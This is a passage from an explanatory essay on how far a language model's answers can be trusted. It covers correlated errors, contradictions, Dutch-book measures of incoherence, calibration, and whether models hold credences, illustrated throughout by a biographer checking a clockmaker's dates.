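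By contrast, when Qwen3 models had reasoning switched on, so that they wrote out their working before answering, they were about equally accurate at turn 100 however many of their earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. First, reinforcement learning rewards reasoning models for completing the task, which may make them less likely to continue the text in the same way. Second, the program removes the working from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn more independently. Its new working did not refer back to its earlier answers. Removing the history also reduced self-conditioning in models without reasoning, but telling them to check their answers did not fully remove it.

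A reasoning model is more easily misled when it has to look at a wrong answer to the problem it is solving. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models incorrect drafts and told them to verify each draft before writing a new solution. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20%. On 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one wrong draft lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 87.5% to 81.7%, and that of the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B from 51.9% to 18.8%. Accuracy still fell when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong. On a number puzzle, the new solutions tended to resemble the draft in structure.

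Repeating a question in the same conversation is therefore a poor way to check an answer. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations where they had already answered the same problem incorrectly and nobody had corrected them. The models became less accurate, and their performance dropped by at least a further 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

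Even within one conversation, an error in one kind of work need not spread to another. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, on runs of 400 records. The model had to count the records, add pairs of numbers and flag records it had already seen. In the second half, it became about six times as likely to make its first mistake in recognizing repeats, but it never lost count in 8,000 steps. When irrelevant text preceded each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, but the text had little measurable effect on the sums. A user who saw a wrong count would have had good reason to distrust the next count, but little reason to distrust the sums.

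### Claims built on other claims

One claim in a response may follow directly from another. Suppose the model writes that the clockmaker was born in 1728 and died in 1790 "at the age of 62". If the parish register gives 1787 for his death, the age is almost certainly wrong too. In this case ρ, the chance that the second answer depends entirely on the first, is close to 1.

Serval shows how such a value can persist. Around step 100 of the record-keeping task, he added 10 to the counter in the model's previous answer. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the false value. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

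*FoE* (2026) describes the errors in a model's written reasoning as trees, in which each error branches from the nearest earlier one whose wrong value or assumption it reuses. Correcting the original error prevented much of the later error, but correcting a later one usually failed to stop new errors because the original was still in the text. The models' own corrections were less reliable because they often changed the wording but kept the wrong value.

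A user who finds an error should therefore look for its source and for any claims the model based on it. If the false date of death came near the end of a reply, it can't have caused an error in the year of birth at the beginning. The user should still trust the year of birth somewhat less, because both dates concern the same obscure man, but should lose more trust in the age at death, which the model could have calculated from the false date. If the user notices the wrong age first, either date may be its source.

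The biographer can partly separate these causes by asking about each date in a new conversation with memory off. If the model again gives 1742 for the apprenticeship, the earlier conversation probably didn't cause that answer, but a gap in the model's knowledge could have.

### Discounts for the clockmaker

The biographer can put rough numbers on the opening example, in which the model said that the workshop opened "probably around 1761". Suppose all the answers came in one reply, with the facts about the clockmaker in chronological order. Before reading the hedge, the biographer gave each of these facts a 60% chance of being right and the multiplication a 99% chance. After reading it, they lower the chance for 1761 to 40%, close to the 36% accuracy that Sadi and colleagues found for hedged answers.

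Because the multiplication is so much more reliable than the dates, its discount needs an adjustment. If A has an average accuracy of μ₁ and B an average accuracy of μ₂, the discount on B is the one calculated from μ₁, multiplied by

√(μ₂(1 − μ₂) ÷ (μ₁(1 − μ₁)))

For accuracies of 60% and 99%, this factor is about 0.2. The values of ρ below are guesses. The date of death has the highest value because the model wrote it after giving the workshop date and may have relied on that date. The town has a lower value because it is a different kind of fact.

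| Answer | Assumed ρ with the workshop date | Trust before | Trust after the hedge | Trust if 1761 proves wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died in 1790 | 0.4 | 60% | 52% | 36% |
| Born in 1728 | 0.3 | 60% | 54% | 42% |
| Apprenticed in 1742 | 0.3 | 60% | 54% | 42% |
| Town of birth | 0.2 | 60% | 56% | 48% |
| 17 × 24 = 408 | 0.01 | 99% | 99.0% | 98.9% |

The hedge should lower trust in the other facts about the clockmaker by four to eight percentage points. That would hardly change what the biographer does, since an answer with a 60% chance of being right already needed checking. A proven error should lower trust in those facts by three times as much. Trust in the multiplication answer, 408, should fall by almost nothing in either case. Even if ρ for the multiplication were 0.05, a proven error in the workshop date would lower trust in 408 by only about 0.6 points.

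These figures give no weight to the plain wording of the other answers. If this model reliably hedges when it guesses, the lack of a hedge on 1728 could cancel the discount, but it would have only a small effect if the model's hedges are as unreliable as those Sadi and colleagues studied.

### When the user does not know ρ

One objection is that users almost never know ρ and can't easily measure it. Suppose the biographer checks two answers about each of 50 people, and the model gets 80% right. Both answers should be wrong for about two people if errors are unrelated and about four if ρ is 0.3, a difference that chance could easily produce.

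Published tests can supply an approximate value of ρ. Qiu used the results of ten randomly chosen systems on SWE-bench Verified to predict how much the scores of the other 119 would vary if their tasks came from fewer repositories. In most of the designs he tried, the prediction for a typical system was within 3% of the measured figure. But ρ differed between systems, mostly falling between 0.007 and 0.073. A user can reasonably take ρ from other models as a first guess and revise it after checking some answers.

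The tests suggest rough groupings:

| How the two answers are related | Plausible ρ | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one question, or one answer worked out from the other | 0.3 to 0.9 | Miller on translated problems, Qiu on templates, *DiagnosticIQ* on question variants |
| Different questions about the same passage or person | 0.1 to 0.5 | Miller on reading tests |
| The same broad type of work | 0.01 to 0.07 | Qiu on software repositories |
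| Nothing in common except the model | Near 0 | An assumption, for a model whose overall accuracy is well known |

The second row is the least certain for a biographer, because reading tests give the model the passage, while the clockmaker's dates come from its weights. Gottesman and Geva give good reason to think that errors about the same person tend to occur together, but they don't give a value for ρ.

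Choosing the right row matters more than estimating ρ precisely. With an average accuracy of 80%, an error of 0.1 in ρ changes the discount by three percentage points for a 50% doubt and by eight for a proven error. Mistaking the third row for the second could lead the biographer to distrust everything the model said about the eighteenth century because of one wrong date.

When it is unclear which row applies, the user can ask what would have made A wrong and whether it would have made B wrong too. Rewording the question about A, as Kim and colleagues did to sort errors, can help answer this. If the model can give the correct year of death when asked differently, its error is little reason to doubt the year of birth. If it gives a different year each time, the biographer should check the clockmaker's other dates before using them.

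## What contradictions between answers show about their reliability

If a model says in one answer that a man was born in 1728 and in another that he began an apprenticeship in 1725, at least one answer is wrong. A reader can see this without an outside source, though the contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. A hedge doesn't prove that any answer is wrong, and an error that doesn't contradict another answer can be found only by checking a source.

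The same is true of stated probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the clockmaker's workshop opened before 1765 and a 50% chance that it opened in 1765 or later. No document could prove that either number alone was wrong, but they add up to 120%, so at least one has to change.

### Checks that need no answer key

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed using contradictions to test models that may be better at a task than their testers. A person who can't judge whether a chess engine's evaluation is right can still notice when it gives opposing evaluations to two equivalent positions, as one engine did. GPT-4 forecast sports records that would get better and then worse again, which a record can't do. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

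Forecasts suit this method because nobody can mark them until the event happens. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, wrote sets of related questions and applied ten checks, including these four:

| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
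| Conditional | P(A) × P(B, given A) = P(A and B) |

The study scored each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. A check counted as failed if its violation was about as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, or worse. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they score more than five times as badly because errors near certainty cost more under the betting rules. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed more than half of the negation checks.

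### Dutch books

Betting can measure contradiction if each probability is treated as a price. If a model gives an event a 70% chance, anyone can buy or sell, for 0.70, a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A Dutch book is a set of bets at these prices that makes a profit whatever happens. With the workshop dates, a trader can sell one ticket on "before 1765" and one on "1765 or later" for a total of 1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the trader owes 1 and keeps 0.20, or 0.10 per ticket.

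The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities is coherent if and only if no Dutch book against it exists. If the probabilities fit a single distribution, each ticket costs exactly its average payout under that distribution. Any combination of bets then has an average profit of zero, so it can't make a profit in every case. The proof of the converse treats each set of probabilities as a point in space. The coherent points form a solid shape with flat sides, and a plane always fits between this shape and any point outside it. The tilt of the plane gives the stakes of a Dutch book against the probabilities at the outside point.

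Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the largest guaranteed profit as a measure of incoherence:

guaranteed profit = max over stakes b of [min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ × (xᵢ − pᵢ)], where Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to event i, xᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and a negative stake means selling. To make the probabilities coherent, at least one of them must move by at least the amount of the profit, and none has to move by more. For the workshop, moving each probability by ten points, to 60% and 40%, makes them coherent.

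One of their examples concerns a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. A model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would be between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1. For the whole range from −1 to 1 it gave 0.8167, although the two parts add up to only 0.7833. A trader can buy a third of a ticket on each part for 0.2611 and sell a third of a ticket on the whole range for 0.2722:

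| Next day's return | Received from the parts | Owed on the whole range | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0.011 |
| 0 to 1 | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0.011 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0.011 |

The total stake is one ticket, so the guaranteed profit is about 0.011 per unit staked. The trader earns this whether the model put the whole range too high or the parts too low, so the trader can't tell from the profit which error the model made.

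### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, each a particular stock on a particular date. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability that the return would fall in each range, and in each combination of two or three ranges, which made 14 questions per stock-day. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model had no access to its other answers, and gave the model the previous 60 days of returns but not the company's name.

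OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit staked. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.199. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, probably in part because next-day returns are so hard to predict that even a very good forecaster has little advantage. Still, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical rankings). Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their accuracy scores.

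Details that should have made no difference sometimes increased GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence about tenfold. The largest increases came from notes saying that the person asking felt optimistic about the stock or had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Mentioning that morning's coffee or a phone battery at 70% also increased incoherence. Optimism might be a reason to change a forecast, but the changed probabilities should still be consistent with each other.

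Random variation explains little of this model's incoherence. It gave the same answer on all five attempts 95% of the time, and averaging the attempts reduced the incoherence only modestly. Asking for all 14 probabilities in one message reduced it much more, to about the level that rounding alone would cause. Consistency among the dates in one reply is therefore weak evidence that they are reliable, because the model had the earlier dates in its context when it wrote the later ones. Agreement between separate conversations is a harder test, though a model can repeat the same error in all of them.

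### Comparing models and judging one answer

The correlation of 0.91 is across models. It could help someone choose between two forecasting models before any of the events happen, but it doesn't show whether a given model's contradictory answers are less accurate than its other answers, which is what the biographer wants to know.

Even for comparing models, some checks are much more informative than others. Paleka and colleagues calculated how strongly violations of each check correlated with the models' Brier scores, using one set of questions from forecasting websites and another they generated from news articles. A positive correlation means less coherent forecasters were also less accurate.

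| Check | Forecasting websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| And/or | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

On the news questions, forecasters that were more consistent on negation were, if anything, less accurate. The researchers tested only a few forecasters, all built on models from 2024, and they attribute part of the overall correlation between consistency and accuracy to better models being both more consistent and more accurate.

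Researchers also tried to improve a forecaster, GPT-4o mini, by removing its contradictions. For each question, a program asked the model several related questions, calculated a coherent set of probabilities from the answers, and kept the new probability for the original question. The forecasts became more coherent on the checks the program had used, but not reliably more accurate or more coherent on other checks. A forecaster could pass several of the checks, including negation, by answering 50% to everything.

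This result may seem to conflict with a theorem. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, extends an earlier proof that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones always improves their total Brier score, whatever the truth turns out to be. For the workshop, the nearest coherent probabilities are 60% and 40%:

| When the workshop opened | Squared errors at 70% and 50% | Squared errors at 60% and 40% |
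|---|---|---|
| Before 1765 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
| 1765 or later | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The total error falls by 0.02 in both cases, but one of the two probabilities always becomes less accurate. If the workshop opened before 1765, the first error rises from 0.09 to 0.16. If it opened later, the second rises from 0.25 to 0.36. The theorem guarantees an improvement for the whole set, but the program kept only one member of each.

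### Models that return only a probability

Some commercial models answer a question with a probability instead of text, so that software can act on the number. A company might send a customer's message to billing whenever the probability that the customer wants a refund is above a threshold. Contradictions matter here because the action may depend on how a programmer happened to word the question. In September 2026, researchers audited one of these typed decision models, TypeSafe's Jev.

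Li, He and Li (*Beyond Calibration*, 2026) gave Jev 160 short texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. For example, one sentence might support another, contradict it, or do neither. They asked about each label separately, and Jev's three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. The total was above 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. When they asked whether a label applied and whether it did not, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Jev's answers vary slightly when someone repeats a question, but that variation would account for a gap of only about 0.013.

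Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, did worse, but part of its incoherence came from how the researchers obtained its probabilities. When they used token probabilities, the average gap was 0.293, and the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When they asked the model to write its probabilities as numbers, the average gap fell to 0.122, and the model accepted both statements more often than it rejected both.

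Dragonevskiy suggests how training could cause such effects. Suppose half of the texts on a subject come from writers who assert a claim and half from writers who deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. A model that predicts these texts perfectly might give the claim a 60% chance after a question in one style and 40% after the same question in the other. More data or a larger model would not remove the contradiction, because each answer is the right prediction of what comes next in that kind of text.

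Jev's contradictions marked, to some extent, the questions that were hard for it. The average gap between a statement and its negation was 0.142 when Jev's probability for the statement was near 50% and 0.018 when it was near 0% or 100%. A contradiction from Jev may therefore give little reason for doubt beyond what its probability already gives. Qwen's token probabilities contradicted each other about as much when it was confident as when it was not. The two models largely agreed on which labels were likely, but the sizes of their contradictions had a correlation of only 0.18, so the sizes depended more on the model than on the text.

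Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested whether the probabilities models give to broad and narrow categories agree. He had Jev and another model, Laya, classify 2,500 questions and requests in two ways. In the direct method, the model chose among all the narrow labels at once. In the two-step method, it gave a probability to each broad category and to each label within every category, and Joy multiplied the two. The methods should give the same probabilities, but both models contradicted themselves. Making Jev's direct answers match its probabilities for the broad categories would have required moving between 22% and 35% of the probability between categories, depending on the data set.

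On one set of 1,000 customer requests, the two-step method lowered Jev's accuracy from 91.0% to 68.1% and raised Laya's from 23.1% to 44.4%. Only one method gave the right label in 271 cases for Jev and 461 for Laya:

| Model | Only the direct answer was right | Only the two-step answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 250 | 21 |
| Laya | 124 | 337 |

The direct answer was usually the better choice for Jev, and the two-step answer for Laya, but Joy needed the correct labels to find this out. In one case, Jev was certain that a request for help with an electricity bill was about paying a bill, but gave no probability to banking, the category that contained that label. It gave a higher probability to utilities, which is also a reasonable category for the request. A contradiction may therefore reflect an ambiguous question more than a gap in the model's knowledge.

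### What incoherence proves about calibration

Incoherent probabilities can still be calibrated. Kato proves that calibration guarantees coherence only on average. If a model's answers about A and about "not A" are both calibrated, their averages match how often each is true, so the averages must add up to 100%, but the probabilities in an individual pair need not. In Kato's example described earlier, where the model always gives "not A" 50%, each pair adds up to 150% or 50%, although the answers are marginally calibrated.

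One incoherent pair of answers doesn't prove that a model is poorly calibrated, but an average probability that is too high or too low does. In Jev's test, exactly one of three labels applied to each text, so a third of the statements that a particular label applied were true. Jev gave these statements an average probability of 38%. Li and colleagues could therefore tell that Jev's probabilities were too high on average without knowing any text's correct label.

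Coherence doesn't guarantee calibration, either. If a model gives a 90% chance that each of 100 craftsmen was born in London and a 10% chance that he was born elsewhere, its answers are coherent even if only 20 were born there. Extreme confidence can also make a model look coherent, because a model that gives 100% to a false claim and 0% to its negation passes the negation check. Dragonevskiy found almost no incoherence in some tests of a model with 7 billion weights, but its confidence on most of those questions was close to the maximum.

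Kato uses a model's incoherence to calculate minimum values for its calibration error, which he calls certificates, without an answer key. A certificate can be much smaller than the incoherence. In one constructed example, the answers are on average 19 percentage points away from coherence, but the certificate for marginal calibration error is only about 6 points. He tested four models, including Jev, on news articles and encyclopedia entries. Seven of the eight combinations of model and data qualified for the main test, and all seven had certificates above zero, from 0.029 for Jev on news to 0.194 for a small Qwen model on encyclopedia entries. Between 170 and 1,580 unlabelled texts were enough to establish that each model was miscalibrated.

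A certificate applies to a set of questions and doesn't show which answers contain the error. Suppose a model's probabilities for A and "not A" add up to 119% on average. Its answers about A could be perfectly calibrated, with all the error in its answers about "not A", or the reverse. Kato proves that asking more related questions doesn't help unless the user assumes something about their answers. If the biographer had reason to believe that the probabilities for "not A" were too high by at most 5 points on average, those for A would have to be too high by at least 14. That reason has to come from something other than the contradiction, such as checking a sample of the answers.

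### Questions about values

All of this assumes that true answers do not conflict with one another. The assumption is safe for dates and stock returns, but Queloz (2025) argues in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* that it may fail for moral and political questions. When two beliefs about geography conflict, one of them must be wrong, and a reasonable person trusts both less until they find the error. According to value pluralism, however, some values conflict irreducibly and cannot be weighed on a common scale. For example, honesty may be a reason to tell a friend a painful truth even though kindness is a reason not to. Someone who notices this conflict has found a dilemma and need not become less confident in either claim.

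Queloz therefore warns against filtering a model's moral claims for consistency, because this might remove true claims along with false ones. Utilitarians, who judge actions by a single value such as the satisfaction of preferences, would disagree. They hold that measuring everything on that scale can in principle settle apparent conflicts between values, so a contradiction would be a sign of error in ethics too.

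Even if pluralism is right, some moral contradictions are still evidence that a model is unreliable. "Honesty favours telling her" and "kindness favours silence" are compatible statements about different reasons. But if a model concludes that the user should tell her, and concludes the opposite when the user rewords the same question, the wording has changed its advice. The user then has a reason to rely less on either conclusion, whichever theory of value is correct.

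### What the biographer can infer from one contradiction

Suppose that the biographer gave the birth year, 1728, and the apprenticeship year, 1725, a 60% chance each before noticing that they conflict. The dates can't both be right. If two wrong dates are as likely to conflict as one right and one wrong date, the chance that a particular one of them is right becomes

μ(1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + μ(1 − ρ))

where μ is the original 60% and ρ is the error correlation. With unrelated errors this is 37.5%. With a ρ of 0.3, the value assumed earlier for the clockmaker's dates, it is about 30%, and there is a 41% chance that both dates are wrong.

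When two answers conflict, the one that was less trustworthy to begin with should lose more trust. If the birth year had started at 90% and the apprenticeship at 60%, and their errors were unrelated, they would fall to 78% and 13%. A model's stated confidence can therefore help to decide between conflicting answers, if it is a good guide to accuracy on such questions.

The contradiction is also evidence about answers that took no part in it. Using the model for grouped questions that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, with a ρ of 0.3, trust in the year of the clockmaker's death changes as follows:

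| What the biographer knows | Trust in the year of death |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% |
| The birth and apprenticeship dates conflict | 46% |
| The register confirms 1728, so 1725 is wrong | 55% |
| The register gives 1731 for the birth, so both dates are wrong | 32% |
| For comparison: one date is wrong and the other is unchecked | 42% |

A contradiction gives slightly less reason to doubt the year of death than a proven error in one particular date. It is also easy to investigate, because looking up the birth year will often settle the apprenticeship date as well. Trust in the multiplication answer, 408, should again hardly fall at all.

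If the biographer can find the cause of the contradiction, it should determine which of the model's other answers they trust less. If the model gives 1728 whenever they ask directly and another year only after a leading question, they should be more careful with its answers to leading questions on any subject, but need not lose much trust in the other dates it gives for the clockmaker. A small mismatch between stated probabilities, such as 41% for an event and 60% for its opposite, rarely matters unless a decision depends on a difference of one percentage point.

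## Whether a single set of beliefs lies behind a model's answers

If a historian says that a clockmaker was born in 1728 and began his apprenticeship in 1725, her listeners will usually conclude that she believes two things that can't both be true, and that she ought to give up at least one of them. If she checks her notes and changes the birth year to 1711, she will also change the age at death she gives, and she will probably remember the correction next week. Her listeners then have some reason to trust the new account more than the old one.

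A language model can produce the same two dates, and at least one of them must still be wrong. The rest of the inference depends on whether the model has anything like the historian's beliefs. If it uses one store of beliefs for every answer, correcting the contradiction should improve other answers too. Without such a store, the contradiction may show only that two separate processes gave different results.

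### The case against a belief store

In experiments on how Claude processes facts, one mechanism supplied the fact that bananas are yellow, and a separate mechanism, unconnected to the first, confirmed that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. According to The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, drew on these experiments when he compared a model to a book in an interview with MIT Technology Review. A book can call pizza the best food on page five and pasta the best food on page 17, and it makes little sense to ask which one the book really prefers. On this account, a model that contradicts itself has used different parts of itself, and nothing coordinates them.

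If dates work the same way, a model that a biographer asks to confirm 1728 may use a different mechanism from the one that produced the date, so its agreement would be some evidence that the date is right. But the model learned both mechanisms from the same training text, so both could produce the same mistake.

Later research at Anthropic suggests that models are less like books than this. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) starts from a contrast in people, who control their breathing mostly without noticing it but can describe a plan to go shopping and reason about it. According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a summary of the research, a model can report some of its internal representations, reason deliberately with them and use them flexibly, while most of its processing stays automatic. The researchers identified these representations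 by measuring the average effect of activations on the model's eventual output across many contexts.

A book has no such workspace. But the workspace contains only what the model is using at the time, so it is not a store of beliefs. The finding does not show whether the same birth year would enter the workspace in every conversation.

### Bets against stated probabilities

Someone who says an event is 70% likely should prefer betting on it to betting against it at even odds. If they don't, they may not believe the 70%. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tried a similar test on seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They obtained each model's probabilities for open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then gave it the market's probabilities and asked it to bet in line with its own beliefs.

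The models often made bets that contradicted their own probabilities. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and the market gives it 70%, the model should bet against the event. No model chose the side that matched its own probability more than 79% of the time in any version of the test, and the GPT models often chose it less than half the time.

Even if a model reasonably learned something from the market, these bets would still be wrong. A model that moved from 60% to 66% after seeing the market's 70% should still bet against the event. Most of the models could also bet correctly in artificial cases such as a fair coin toss. They bet in similar directions whether the instructions rewarded total winnings or penalized large losses more heavily. Something fairly steady other than the model's stated probability therefore guided the bets.

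In another test, the researchers gave models some of a patient's measurements and recorded each model's probability of diabetes, then supplied the remaining measurements and recorded it again. Bayes' rule gives the second probability each model should have reached, based on its first answer and its own estimates of how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes. The model's actual second answer typically differed from that probability by about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and by about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the diagnosis worse than the first, although the model had more information.

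Such failures also occurred in models that were accurate or well calibrated on the questions. A model's stated confidence can match its accuracy without guiding what it does. The clockmaker's biographer might find that the model hedges where it should but still gives 1761 as a firm date when it writes a chronology.

### Whether models have credences

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that when researchers say a model is 75% confident, they usually mean it literally. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive.

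One argument that models have credences, or degrees of confidence, is that these could explain some of their abilities. For example, a model can move through a simulated environment using text commands and then describe its layout, perhaps because it has credences about where things are. But it might instead rely on statistical patterns in language. Probes offer other evidence, since they can often predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. This shows that the activations contain information about truth, but not that the model believes anything. A probe would also work if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true statements.

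Keeling and Street also doubt that the usual measurements would reveal a model's credences if it had them. A stated percentage is one random draw from several that the model might have given. The share of sampled answers that agree depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is:

probability of token k = exp(xₖ ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(xᵢ ÷ T)

Here xₖ is the model's raw score for token k and T is the temperature. Suppose that each year is a single token, and that at a temperature of 1 a model answers 1728 in 80% of samples and 1731 in the rest. It would answer 1728 in 94% of samples at a temperature of 0.5, and in 67% at a temperature of 2. The model has learned the same things about the clockmaker in all three cases, so these figures can't all be its credence. The temperature used in training, usually 1, is the least arbitrary choice, but Keeling and Street know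 of no established reason why even samples at that temperature should reveal credences.

Token probabilities raise a further problem, because they apply to words, while beliefs are about claims that people can express in many ways. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a solution. They ask whether a claim is true, then add up the probabilities of all the ways the model might say yes and all the ways it might say no:

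credence = P(yes in any form) ÷ (P(yes in any form) + P(no in any form))

If the model has a 45% chance of saying yes, a 15% chance of saying no and a 40% chance of avoiding the question, its credence is 75%. Under this definition, a model's credences in a claim and its negation don't have to add up to 100%, because Hofweber and colleagues treat that kind of coherence as a requirement of rationality, not as part of what a credence is.

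A user can rely on a confidence score that has proved accurate without settling whether a single set of beliefs lies behind the model's answers, just as people can rely on a barometer that has no beliefs about the weather. The question matters when someone takes a low score to mean that the model is in doubt and ought to reconsider.

### One hidden number for each question

Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. They don't require anyone to find the beliefs inside the system. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) presents a way to test how well such predictions work, but leaves open whether interpretationism is correct.

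The researchers gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. Some cases described patients who might need a test for kidney disease. Others came from games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf. The rest described social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. Each case had one unknown, such as whether a particular player was the werewolf. The researchers asked about it in 16 ways: a numerical probability, two ratings on five-step scales and 13 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to vote the player out.

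Smolin and Wilder's statistical model gives each case one hidden number, z, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the language model's degree of belief. It assumes that z is the only thing connecting the 16 answers. The stated probability varies at random around z, and each yes-or-no decision follows a simple rule:

log-odds of yes = α + β × log-odds of z, where β is greater than 0

The values of α and β depend on the prompt but are the same for every case in an area. Suppose a prompt tells the language model to act if the probability is above one third. If α is 2.08 and β is 3, it will act 11% of the time when z is 20%, 50% of the time when z is one third, and 89% of the time when z is 50%. A larger β would make this rate change more abruptly with z.

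The researchers estimated α and β from one set of cases. For new cases, they calculated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. If the answers had nothing in common, the stated probabilities would not have helped predict the decisions. The researchers measured the predictions by concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for weaker ones. Using two hidden numbers for each case did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as z did when calculated from all the remaining answers.

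These results seem to conflict with those of Pal and colleagues. One likely reason is that Smolin and Wilder included newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra. Their test is also more lenient in one respect, because it estimates the probability at which a model switches from no to yes instead of assuming that the model follows the instructions exactly. A model that always bet as if events were 15 percentage points less likely than it had stated could do well on their test but often bet on the wrong side in Pal and colleagues' test. Weaker models behaved somewhat like this, often needing a higher probability to act when the prompt described a bet than when it gave an equivalent threshold. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

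More importantly for anyone asking about a model's other answers, the test does not check whether the model's beliefs about different things fit together. All 16 prompts about a case concern the same unknown, and the statistical model does not connect one case's z to another's. A model could act consistently on a 70% probability that the clockmaker's workshop opened before 1765 and, separately, on the conflicting 50% probability that it opened in 1765 or later. Its answers about each claim would still be predictable.

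The results do support the narrower inference that a capable model will probably advise against carving 1761 on a plaque if it gives that date a low probability. The biographer learns nothing about the birth year from this consistency between answers.

### How beliefs about different things fit together

A model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief that Oslo is in Norway would then be less secure than its belief about Paris, because it has not ruled out a conflicting claim. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure how well a belief holds up alongside other statements that the model does not reject:

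stability of S = share of those statements x for which P(S, given x) > t

Here t is the model's threshold for believing a statement. If the probability of S stays above t given 176 of 200 such statements, the stability of S is 0.88.

The researchers estimated the probabilities with probes on 12 open-weight models. The probes classified statements as true, false or neither. The "neither" category covered statements about invented places, medicines and words. To find the probability of S given x, the researchers probed sentences of the form "Given x, S". In a typical model, average stability was 0.88 for statements about city locations, 0.71 for medicine uses and 0.74 for word meanings. In a typical model, the probability of a statement on its own explained less than half of the variation in stability.

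Unlike Smolin and Wilder's test, this one also shows whether probabilities for different statements are compatible. At most 0.21% of the pairs in any combination of model and subject met all the conditions for coherence. In the logic the researchers use, "given x, S" is true only when S is true and x is not false, so one condition is that it can't be more likely than S alone. But the departures from coherence were usually small. Making a pair coherent typically required changing each probability by about 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for words.

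Near-coherence does not prove that a model's answers come from a single set of beliefs. Separate mechanisms that are each usually right would also produce it, because true statements can't contradict one another. Subjects where the model is often wrong would provide better evidence. If its false statements fit together as well as its true ones do, that would suggest that it derives them from the same information.

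Dies and colleagues also compared statements that had similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged the models about each one three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's probability for its first answer moved more, on average, when the statement was less stable. The median differences were only about one to three percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in just 11 of the 36.

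Stability may also partly measure how easily an added sentence disturbs the model or the probe, rather than how beliefs relate to each other. Most pairs of statements in such a test are unrelated. Learning that Surat is in India should not affect a belief about Oslo, so a fall in that belief's probability may only reflect this disturbance. The researchers also point out that a false belief can be highly stable. A model that never abandoned the wrong year for the clockmaker's death would not be more reliable for being stable.

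### Standards for belief

Interpretationists could take Smolin and Wilder's results as evidence of beliefs about particular questions. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs from a language model's behaviour alone, partly because a model can't receive the money from a bet and may not care about it. They recommend looking inside the model for a representation of truth, and set four requirements that it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

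| Requirement | What the representation should do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
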